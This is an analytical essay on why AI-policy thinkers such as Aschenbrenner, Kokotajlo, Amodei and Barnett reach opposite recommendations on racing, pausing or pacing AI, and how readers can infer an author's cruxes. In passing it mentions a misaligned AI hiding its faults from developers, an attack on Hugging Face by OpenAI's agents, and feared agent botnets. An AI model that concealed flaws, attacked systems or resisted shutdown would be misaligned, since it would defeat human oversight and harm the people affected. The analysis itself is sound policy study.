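Plan A would forbid companies from letting AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about their research, which Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), meant "everything but the model weights". Companies in several countries would be free to catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing. To allow this, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone.

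| Question | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and his group |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI automate AI research? | About 2027 | Median of the end of 2028 |
| How much extra time will alignment need? | Perhaps six months at a critical point | Probably more than a year, perhaps more than a decade |
| What will China do? | Compete in earnest, and steal what it lacks | Follow American research closely |
| Can the two countries agree before superintelligence? | Very unlikely, and any deal would be unstable | 5 to 20 per cent chance of something like Plan A |
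| Who might misuse superintelligence? | Mainly dictators, rogue states and terrorists | Those, and American companies or a president |

The two plans are also two years apart, so Kokotajlo's group had seen more when it wrote Plan A. That can't fully explain the opposite recommendations, because the group had already asked for coordination with China in its earlier list.

### The chance of an agreement

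The obvious explanation for the opposite advice is that Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is hopeless and Kokotajlo doesn't. Aschenbrenner calls the idea "fanciful". He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, and so would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, under which each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would not have changed much.

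Kokotajlo's group accepts much of this. It gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, which Aschenbrenner could fairly call slim. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's authors gave the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040. The same author gave a secret project only about a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI better than top human experts undetected, because it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The provision for destroying new data centres also addresses the temptation to cheat, since a country that broke the agreement would lose what it had built under it.

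What divides them more is how dangerous they think the race would be without a deal. Suppose that Henry and Iris, two more imaginary advisers, care only about avoiding catastrophe. Both give a deal a 10 per cent chance of success. Both think the risk would be 15 per cent if it succeeded, which is roughly Kokotajlo's own figure for Plan A, and that a failed attempt would add 2 percentage points to the risk of racing by using up some of America's lead. Henry thinks that racing carries a 55 per cent risk. If America tries for a deal, he expects a risk of

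0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 57% = 52.8%,

so he recommends trying. Iris thinks that racing carries a 20 per cent risk. Her figure for trying is

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 22% = 21.3%,

so she recommends racing. They have the same values, the same forecast for AI and the same low opinion of a deal's chances.

Kokotajlo resembles Henry, since he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. Aschenbrenner is probably closer to Iris. He warns that failure to control much smarter systems "could easily be catastrophic" (Aschenbrenner 2024), but he considers the problem solvable. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts him as an optimist by MIRI's standards, because Aschenbrenner expects the methods researchers already have in mind to work.

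### Six months or ten years

Both plans are meant to buy time for safety, and they differ most in their assumptions about how much is needed. Aschenbrenner imagines that developers might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or spend much of their computing power on alignment research. They could do so comfortably with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one, so his safety policy is to lengthen the lead.

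Kokotajlo thinks that developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. They can't just fix faults as they appear, because a misaligned system that understood its situation might hide them until it was too late. If humans did the research alone, he doubts that even ten years would be enough. He hopes that huge numbers of AI systems as good as the best human researchers, and much faster, could do it in a few years, if those systems were honest. The longest lead that Aschenbrenner thinks America can get is shorter than that.

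How long alignment will take looks like a crux. If Aschenbrenner came to believe that it would take ten years, his argument for a two-year lead would fail, and he would have to choose between a deal he thinks is unstable and a race he thinks is lost. If Kokotajlo came to believe that six months would be enough, he would lose much of his case for waiting until 2040. He would still worry about jobs, war and concentrated power, so he might not support a race.

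Plan A also depends on alignment not being too hard. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that alignment must be hard enough for the world to need the plan and easy enough for researchers to finish before the deal collapses. Someone more pessimistic about alignment than Kokotajlo would have reason to prefer a complete shutdown. Plan A rejects a shutdown, predicting that it would break down and the race would resume. The disagreement with supporters of a shutdown is therefore partly about how long governments would keep each kind of agreement.

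### The same belief about China

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both think that China relies heavily on American research. Aschenbrenner wants companies to lock down their laboratories because he expects Chinese spies to take the key algorithms otherwise. Kokotajlo reasons that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing America will slow China too. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also wants those companies to publish much of what Aschenbrenner wants them to guard.

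The shared belief doesn't settle whether to choose secrecy or publication. Someone who wants to preserve a lead has reason to choose secrecy, while someone who thinks a large lead is dangerous in anyone's hands has reason to publish.

They don't agree on everything about China. Aschenbrenner assumes an all-out Chinese effort. He argues that China can already make adequate chips and thinks it could build power plants faster than America, since in a decade it added about as much generating capacity as America has in total. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* disputes that China wants AGI that much. It calls the Chinese Communist Party's appetite for AGI "remarkably small" and suggests that a race might frighten the party's leaders more than it attracted them. If so, a deal would be easier, and an American sprint might provoke the competition it was meant to win. Some critics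 of Plan A object that China might accept equality with America but would never sign a deal that kept it in second place.

Aschenbrenner's premises can also lead to the opposite conclusion without any extra optimism about China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These assumptions might motivate an American race, but they argue that such a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining democracy at home. Aschenbrenner sees the danger of war too, and writes that countries will have tremendous incentives to strike first, but he hopes a large American lead will persuade rivals to negotiate. It is a question of fact whether a rival that is losing badly will negotiate or attack, but there is no close precedent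 for answering it.

### What is left for values

This first comparison can be explained almost entirely without a difference in values. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. Kokotajlo fears that a few companies will choose the values of powerful AI behind closed doors. Both want to keep anyone from settling humanity's future alone. Kokotajlo doesn't oppose economic growth, either. He told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and Plan A forecasts growth of about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, during the slowdown.

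Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner may still differ on how bad lasting Chinese domination would be compared with extinction. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad should fear a failed deal more than someone who thinks it would be half as bad. Mowshowitz says he would happily trade away half of everything humanity could reach in space to get a deal, and admits that others might not. Aschenbrenner's language about tyranny suggests he would want a much better bargain. But Henry and Iris reached opposite recommendations without differing on this, so the texts don't show that such a difference is needed to explain the disagreement.

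### A clash of values that turns on a belief

The taxonomy of Amadori and colleagues makes the same point about larger groups. Their "dominance doctrine" says that the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Their "extinction doctrine" says that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Like the supporters of a race and of a halt in the debate over chips, the two sides largely agree about the pace and power of AI and part over whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. (A "replacement doctrine" covers people who expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the economy or the international order.)

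A patriot can oppose racing to build superintelligence. If they thought nobody could control it, they would have no reason to want America to build it first, since it would kill Americans along with everyone else. So an argument between someone who favors American dominance and someone who warns of extinction may be about whether superintelligence can be controlled, even if it sounds like a clash between patriotism and concern for all humanity.

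The change doesn't work as neatly in the other direction. If Yudkowsky became convinced that developers could control superintelligence, he wouldn't necessarily want America to win a race, because he might distrust whoever gave the machine its orders. Amadori and colleagues themselves note that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to subvert a democracy from within.

They sort experts by their forecasts, so their categories can't show differences in what the experts value. They name Aschenbrenner among those who fit one doctrine fairly cleanly, although he calls control an unsolved problem and says the world may need to slow down for it. He differs from Kokotajlo by degree, over months or years of extra work, and a taxonomy based on whether AI can be controlled can miss that.

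The categories are still useful for finding where to look. Amadori and colleagues report that many people in the dominance category also see a significant chance of catastrophe, and that some in the extinction category accept that countries will compete fiercely. The latter expect disaster partly because competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Two people can therefore agree that a race is under way but disagree about whether joining it makes anyone safer.

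### Signers of the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and Hinton. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, describes how people who worry about AI have since split into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of market competition or China, and that its own company or country should build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because developers couldn't control it or it would give someone total power.

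Tegmark says that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. He offered his institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. But a missing signature doesn't prove what Camp A believes. Someone at a top company told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

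The people who signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 had much less in common than it suggests. A person could sign it with a risk estimate of 2 per cent or 90 per cent. In the list reproduced by Amadori and colleagues, Hinton's estimate is 50 per cent, well above Amodei's range, which also includes deliberate misuse. Nor did signers have to agree on whether governments could stop the race or whether companies could win it safely, the two questions that later divided them.

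Replies to Tegmark's post mostly concern those beliefs. One commenter proposed redefining the camps by which task people think is nearly impossible. Those who think it is stopping the race work on safe superintelligence, and those who think it is making superintelligence safe under race conditions try to stop the race. A commenter who leans towards Camp A complained that supporters of a ban ignore world politics, with Russia at war in Europe and China threatening Taiwan. He also doubted that developers would get only one attempt at superintelligence, since they could learn from slightly weaker systems. An OpenAI employee objected that a ban would push development into secret projects, which he considered terrible for safety.

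Another commenter said he changed sides when he realised how hard alignment was. He used to think "let's build it before someone evil". His account is better evidence than any of the arguments because he dropped the recommendation when he lost the belief it depended on, though it is only one person's account of his own reasoning.

Values come up in the replies. One person who had signed in 2023 said he would gladly sign the 2025 statement if it dropped its condition on public support, arguing that voters had been wrong to oppose smallpox vaccines and seat belts. Another commenter thought it grossly immoral to subject people to extreme risks without their consent. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about this. The first commenter's values kept him from signing, but they did not move him to Camp A, because he still wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe.

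Some members of Camp B would accept superintelligence once it was safe, and others never want anyone to build it, a difference that may also divide Russell from Moore. Several commenters pointed out that both groups in Camp B recommend the same thing today.

### Barnett's trade-offs

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, says outright that his values set him apart. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, but he disagrees with most of its members about slowing AI down. He thinks these differences should count at least as much as whether his overall estimate of existential risk matches theirs.

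He accepts two trade-offs that many of them reject. He would allow a more than negligible increase in existential risk if it brought the benefits of AI sooner, because he gives substantial weight to people alive now and thinks AI could cure ageing. But he says he probably wouldn't raise the chance of extinction by something like 40 percentage points for such a cure. He is also largely comfortable with AI systems taking over from humans as the most powerful beings on Earth. He thinks that advanced AI systems will probably be conscious and share many human moral ideas, and that it is arbitrary to prefer human control just because we are human.

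The second trade-off alone could produce opposite advice. Suppose Jack and Kate agree that AI carries a 20 per cent chance of humans losing power but surviving, and a separate 3 per cent chance of extinction. They also agree that a restriction would lower these to 10 and 2 per cent, and that extinction would be 20 times as bad as the restriction. Jack thinks losing power would be as bad as extinction, so for him the restriction would prevent (0.10 + 0.01) × 20 = 2.2 times as much expected harm as it caused, and he supports it. Kate doesn't mind humans losing power, so she counts only the lower chance of extinction. That makes the ratio 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and she opposes the restriction. If a survey counted both outcomes as existential catastrophes, Jack and Kate would both answer 23 per cent.

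Barnett may well resemble Kate, but his beliefs also differ from his critics'. He thinks it unlikely that any single AI could overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects even misaligned systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people. He worries more about whether humans and AI systems have reasons to cooperate than about whether they share goals. He thinks alignment is probably manageable, because people can judge the behaviour of a system slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help align the next one. He also expects governments to regulate AI too heavily even if nobody urges them to. These beliefs alone would lead someone with Jack's values to oppose many restrictions.

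Barnett's recommendation is less extreme than the word "acceleration" suggests. In August 2025, Denkenberger's *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* asked effective altruists to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Barnett chose the seventh position, "no regulations, no subsidy", and observed that nobody who had voted by then was more favourable to speed. He wanted this policy only for now, because he considered existing systems no riskier than smartphones. Once AI agents improved significantly, he would make developers liable for harm and let AI systems own property, sign contracts and sue. His choice of policy therefore depends partly on what he believes current systems can do.

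The substantive replies to Barnett argued mainly with his beliefs. One person agreed that a sudden AI takeover was fairly unlikely but thought it likely enough to guard against. Another disputed the idea of using each model to align the next, citing experiments in which a chain of increasingly strong models helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. A critic answered his claim that governments regulate nearly everything too much by saying that they regulate synthetic biology too little. The critic also saw about a 3 per cent chance that within the year someone would build AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. He or she thought the danger of foreign theft justified strict security rules even if alignment were easy. Barnett reports that a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding his company.

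These replies could weaken his case without changing his mind. To win Kate over, a critic would have to persuade her that the restriction cut the chance of extinction itself by more than 5 percentage points. Evidence that AI systems would peacefully take power from humans might alarm Jack, but it wouldn't matter to her.

### Which cases survive

The poll is a useful check on Barnett's claim because effective altruists share more values than most groups do. Among 39 voters, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI at a safety-minded American laboratory. Denkenberger warns that the sample is tiny, but it still shows that people in one movement can hold opposite positions.

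He also gives an example in which two people who want only to minimise existential risk would make different recommendations because of a single belief. Both weigh the risk from AI against other dangers that AI could end, as on Bostrom's impersonal view. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and AI built now carries 10 per cent, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if the risk from AI falls below about 9 per cent in that time. Someone who expects safety research to bring it down to 8 per cent should recommend waiting, and someone who expects 9.5 per cent should recommend building now.

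Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree about the pace and power of AI but recommend opposite courses. Their different beliefs about alignment can explain this, so their example supports only a limited version of the claim that the same beliefs can lead to opposite plans. The 2023 statement doesn't support even that version, because its signers had agreed only that the risk deserved attention.

Barnett's case is the only one in which a stated difference in values would be enough to reverse the advice, but it doesn't isolate that difference because his beliefs also favour speed. A cleaner case would be someone who shared Kokotajlo's forecast that people will probably lose control of AI, but recommended building it quickly anyway because they didn't mind who was in charge afterwards.

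## Recovering an author's cruxes from a published plan

Barnett explains which values and beliefs separate him from other effective altruists. Most people who publish plans explain much less, so a reader has to infer what would change an author's mind from the recommendations and the arguments for them. Philosophers and military planners have developed ways of finding unstated assumptions, though neither group designed them to work out what an author believes.

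### Needed and used assumptions

In *Identifying Implicit Assumptions* (1982), the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished the assumptions that an argument needs from those that the person making it used. Suppose a friend tells you to take an umbrella because the forecast is for rain. Whatever your friend was thinking, the argument needs the assumption that the forecast is reliable enough to justify carrying an umbrella. Your friend may have used a stronger assumption, such as that the forecast is never wrong. Or they may have looked at the clouds and mentioned the forecast because it sounded more authoritative.

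Without knowing anything about the author, a reader can test whether a recommendation needs an assumption by supposing the assumption false and asking whether the recommendation would still make sense. The text is only indirect evidence of which assumptions the author actually used, because authors often believe far more than their advice requires and sometimes overlook an assumption it needs.

The assumptions a recommendation depends on also tend to be weak. Anna and Ben both wanted to restrict AI, and to support that they had to believe only that a restriction would do more good than harm. Their recommendation didn't depend on either one's particular estimate of the danger.

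Critics can easily overstate what someone must believe to recommend a plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position", namely that good operations and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI while encouraging competitors to copy its safety practices. But a weaker belief would be enough. If Amodei thought the risk was 40 per cent without Anthropic and 30 per cent with it, he could want the company to exist and still find 30 per cent unacceptable. Amodei makes this comparison, without the numbers, when he argues that a company like his could lower the overall risk. Mowshowitz is right about what Amodei believes, because Amodei also says that the right choices can make the risks very small, but a reader couldn't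 have deduced that from the strategy.

### Assumption-Based Planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, and Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. It is for organisations that already have a plan and want to know how it might fail. The planners list the plan's assumptions and look for any that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these assumptions, the planners choose signposts, which are observable signs that it is failing. They also plan shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

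A load-bearing assumption resembles a crux, but a plan can depend on something its author never considered. Planners in an organisation can ask one another why they included a measure, but an outside reader usually can't. The method therefore mostly gives that reader a list of the assumptions the plan needs and the events to watch for.

However, shaping and hedging actions are a clue to what the author believes, because people rarely guard against something they think can't happen. Plan A's provision for destroying new data centres, for example, suggests a belief that the deal could collapse, and one author has said so. Amodei wants to slow AI down and tighten chip controls at the same time, so he probably thinks a slowdown could endanger the American lead. The Indian Express's summary of his September essay confirms this, reporting that he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone if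 Chinese ones are free to keep advancing.

### Six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

**The order of priorities** is weak evidence of what an author cares about most. Authors may start with the measure they care about most, the easiest one, or the one that makes the others possible. Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and he says they are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He adds that nobody has to take his steps strictly in order. His ordering therefore doesn't show that he cares more about outside evaluation than about China.

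The space an author gives to a subject is also a poor guide to the author's beliefs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notices that Amodei's second essay hardly mentions international coordination. He infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. Amodei may instead have said little about coordination because the essay is largely an outline for legislation, which can't bind China.

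**Burdens that an author accepts** are somewhat better evidence, since people who don't mean what they say usually avoid making sacrifices for it. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, it is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. But Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage if governments impose it on everyone else. A company that expected this might pay for evaluators even if it weren't worried about its models.

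A reader can learn more when an author rejects an ally's measure, because allies agree on so much that few explanations remain. Lifland and Amodei both want AI companies to slow down, but Lifland also wants them to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international deal probably necessary. Amodei expects much more from an extra year or two than Lifland does. There is still more than one possible crux. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, so persuading him that it was feasible would not be enough to change his mind.

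The next things to look for are **stated conditions**, because an author who writes "if X, then Y" tells readers how the recommendation would change with circumstances. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. He would then want companies to go as slowly as they could without losing to China. His support for a long pause therefore depends on a belief that China might agree to a deal, and readers can follow the negotiations to see whether his conditions for resuming have been met. Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely is harder to use, because he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

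**Revisions after news** are even better evidence of an author's cruxes than stated conditions, because they show what the author did when something changed, while a stated condition is only a prediction. But news rarely changes one thing at a time, so it can be hard to tell which change led to the revision.

**Direct questions** may be the best evidence, because the questioner can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. One could ask Amodei whether he would still want a slowdown if AI had stopped speeding up AI research. But he would be predicting his own behaviour, and authors may choose the reasons they give to suit an audience. An evasive answer would be weaker evidence than a specific promise that requires a sacrifice, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

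### Timelines that moved while the advice stayed

Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen lengthened their median timelines for strong AGI by two to four years. The joint Asterisk essay attributes the change to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. In April 2026 the group shortened its timelines.

Their central recommendation changed little. Plan A, published after the forecasts had moved in both directions, kept the early list's call for coordination between the United States and China. Lifland was still asking for a deal in December 2026.

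A simple calculation shows why a few years might make so little difference. Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn to align superintelligence. Governments would have to delay it by seven years if it would otherwise arrive in three, or by five years if it would otherwise arrive in five. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. America couldn't gain enough time just by using up that lead, so it would need a deal in either case. If superintelligence were 15 years away, researchers would have enough time without one. Timelines could therefore be a crux for the group, but only if they changed much more than they did.

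The group's recommendations did become more urgent. The early list recommended that the two countries slow down if necessary, while in December 2026 Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible. Shorter timelines could explain this, as could the attack by OpenAI's agents in July or the first steps towards cooperation on AI between Washington and Beijing that autumn. The revisions are good evidence that a shift of two to four years in timelines doesn't change the group's mind about a deal, but they don't show why it came to want an immediate pause.

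### A pledge dropped, then a call to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Someone who saw only these recommendations might conclude that Anthropic had become less worried about AI and then more worried.

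Anthropic's explanation in February was mostly about circumstances. The company wrote that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness first. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is an argument against pausing unilaterally, and it doesn't imply that AI had turned out to be safer than Anthropic had feared.

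In September, Amodei attributed his new position mainly to changes in AI: faster progress, the attack on Hugging Face, and models that had become worth studying. But he wanted companies to slow down together. Anthropic could have believed throughout that one company achieves little by stopping alone, since that belief is consistent with both the February policy and the September essay.

Political circumstances may have influenced the September essay too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei conceded that his earlier proposals had not been enough, but said they had felt like all that was possible. Over the summer, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing, and an attack by AI agents gave the public a concrete example of the danger. He may have asked for more in September partly because he expected more people to listen. A change in his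 advice therefore does not necessarily reflect a change in his estimate of the risk.

### Reconstructing *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei's September essay is a useful test because he explains his reasons. A reader can first work from the recommendations alone and then check the result against the beliefs he states. Amodei proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, much the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks.
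- **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need an antitrust waiver to do this, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. They start with narrow measures, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. The most ambitious level is a full pause.

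The table lists what each step needs, with a signpost of the kind Dewar recommends. These entries are inferences from the steps, not Amodei's own list.

| Step | Needed assumptions | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies' own reports aren't enough. Evaluators can recognise unsafe practices and remain independent, and someone will act on what they find. | A serious accident at a company whose evaluators had found nothing wrong |
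| Democratic coordination | Extra time is worth having. Companies won't slow down enough on their own. They can agree on limits that work and don't cost too much of the lead over China. | Capabilities rise as fast as before, or Chinese models overtake American ones |
| Global coordination | At least one useful agreement is possible, and each side can either check compliance or tolerate some cheating. | China refuses even the narrowest agreement, or secretly breaks it |

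Critics of the essay have challenged several of these assumptions. The American Conservative doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because a co-founder of one of METR's reported funders now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture. The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could enforce a speed limit. Amodei models it on SALT, the American and Soviet arms talks that led to limits on missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside might be able to tell the difference, but China would have to let them in. These criticisms are about whether the plan would work, and they don't show whether Amodei thought about measurement and felt confident or didn't think about it.

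### Two people who could have written the three steps

Laura and Martin are imaginary advisers who would both recommend all three steps.

Laura sees a 20 per cent chance that companies will lose control of AI within a few years at the present pace, and thinks two more years of research would halve that risk. She wants evaluators to catch misaligned models, joint limits to gain those two years, and agreements with China to gain more time.

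Martin thinks the chance of losing control is almost zero, and he wants AI to advance as fast as possible. His worry is that a bad accident would frighten governments into freezing AI development for decades. At full speed, he sees a 15 per cent chance of this each year. He thinks pacing would make progress a fifth slower but cut the yearly chance of a freeze to 3 per cent. If each year's progress is complete before any freeze begins, the progress he should expect over ten years, measured in years of full-speed progress, is

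(1 − 0.85¹⁰)/0.15 = 5.4 without pacing, and

0.8 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰)/0.03 = 7.0 with pacing.

Martin therefore recommends slowing down to go faster. He wants evaluators to prevent accidents, joint limits so that one reckless company can't ruin things for the rest, and agreements with China because an accident there could cause the same panic. His position isn't far-fetched, since *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

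Recommending the three steps rules out some beliefs. No reasonable person would recommend them while thinking that the present pace was safe and politically sustainable, that outside inspection was useless, or that even a small slowdown would give China a decisive victory. But someone who believed that nobody can ever build superintelligence safely might still recommend them, accepting pacing as the best available start toward a permanent halt. Amodei's explanation rules out that belief in his case, because he writes that pacing doesn't mean halting and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

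Amodei's support for export controls doesn't show that he assumes China won't stop racing. A column in The New Indian Express draws that conclusion from a formal model of a race with four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The column places Amodei's essay in the last category. But export controls make sense even if China only might not stop, and he also recommends trying to reach agreements with it.

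### What he says he believes

Amodei's stated reasons put him much closer to Laura than to Martin. He lists loss of control among the serious risks of AI, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He also states several of the assumptions in the table, including that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom and that pacing needs outside verification.

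He also shares some of Martin's enthusiasm. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This suggests that he sees delay as a serious harm, which a reader could not have learned from the three steps alone.

Readers also couldn't have worked out from the steps how soon Amodei expects trouble. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, so readers know what he predicts but not the beliefs behind it.

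A stated reason isn't necessarily a crux either. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down, AI's role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, but doesn't say whether either would have been enough without the other. His fear of a more capable swarm rests on "the accelerating rate of AI capability development", so his concern about the attack depends partly on his concern about speed. A sharp slowdown in progress would weaken both reasons, but if companies learned to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face, his concern about speed would remain. The acceleration is therefore the better candidate for a crux. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the second essay, in which Amodei proposes speed limits specifically to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

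Some critics explain the plan by Anthropic's interests instead of its chief executive's beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to go public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company could benefit from a limit on every company's pace whether or not it feared its own models, so the proposal doesn't show which motive is stronger. A better test would be whether Amodei still supported pacing on terms that let Anthropic's competitors catch up.

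### The endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all publicly supported Amodei on the day the essay came out (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Their replies don't show that they had come to share his beliefs.

Altman's response was the most specific. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the access employees have. This is some evidence that he accepts the assumptions behind the first step, but it doesn't commit him to limits on progress or to any view of China. He also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have reached his view before he read the essay, perhaps because OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

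Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither his reply nor Altman's amounts to a full endorsement. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a different policy from Amodei's. ChinaTalk distinguishes delayed releases from pacing, because a company that delays its releases can keep building more capable models as fast as before. Musk's follow-up therefore tells us more than his first reply, since it suggests that he either doesn't want research to slow or doesn't think anyone can slow it.

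Hassabis's support fits either Laura's beliefs or Martin's. The three endorsements also aren't independent, since each man could see what his rivals were saying, and refusing might have made his company look reckless.

The three men's support also doesn't refute the suspicion that Amodei's plan is a cartel. Anthropic's rivals would probably object to a plan that only raised their costs, but all three men run large companies that could afford evaluators, and rules that kept newcomers out would benefit them too. Support from a small developer that would struggle to pay for evaluators would be better evidence that the plan appeals to people for its safety benefits.

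### Asking experts directly

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI. He asked them when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible", and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He defined AGI for all respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Published plans are rarely this easy to compare, because each author answers different questions in different terms.

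The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control, thought others had overstated the catastrophic risks, and tended to want AGI sooner. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and favoured more caution. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 for the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while people who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8.

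The survey also shows how little a general recommendation reveals. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.7 on that statement, and safety researchers averaged 4.7. When Field asked whether people overstate those risks, the industry group averaged 3.6 and the safety researchers 1.6. People in industry tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but also to think that people overstate them. A reader who saw only their answers to the first question would probably have misjudged many of them.

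Field also tried to change people's beliefs. He gave each person one of four texts, including an extract from *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI, and asked about the nine statements again. The answers barely changed, so the experiment couldn't show what people would recommend if they changed their minds. The correlation between wanting AGI soon and trusting the off switch doesn't show that the off switch is anyone's crux. Someone might want AGI for other reasons and then find it comfortable to believe the off switch would work.

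Among people who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent trusted the off switch, against 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, which could also explain the difference.

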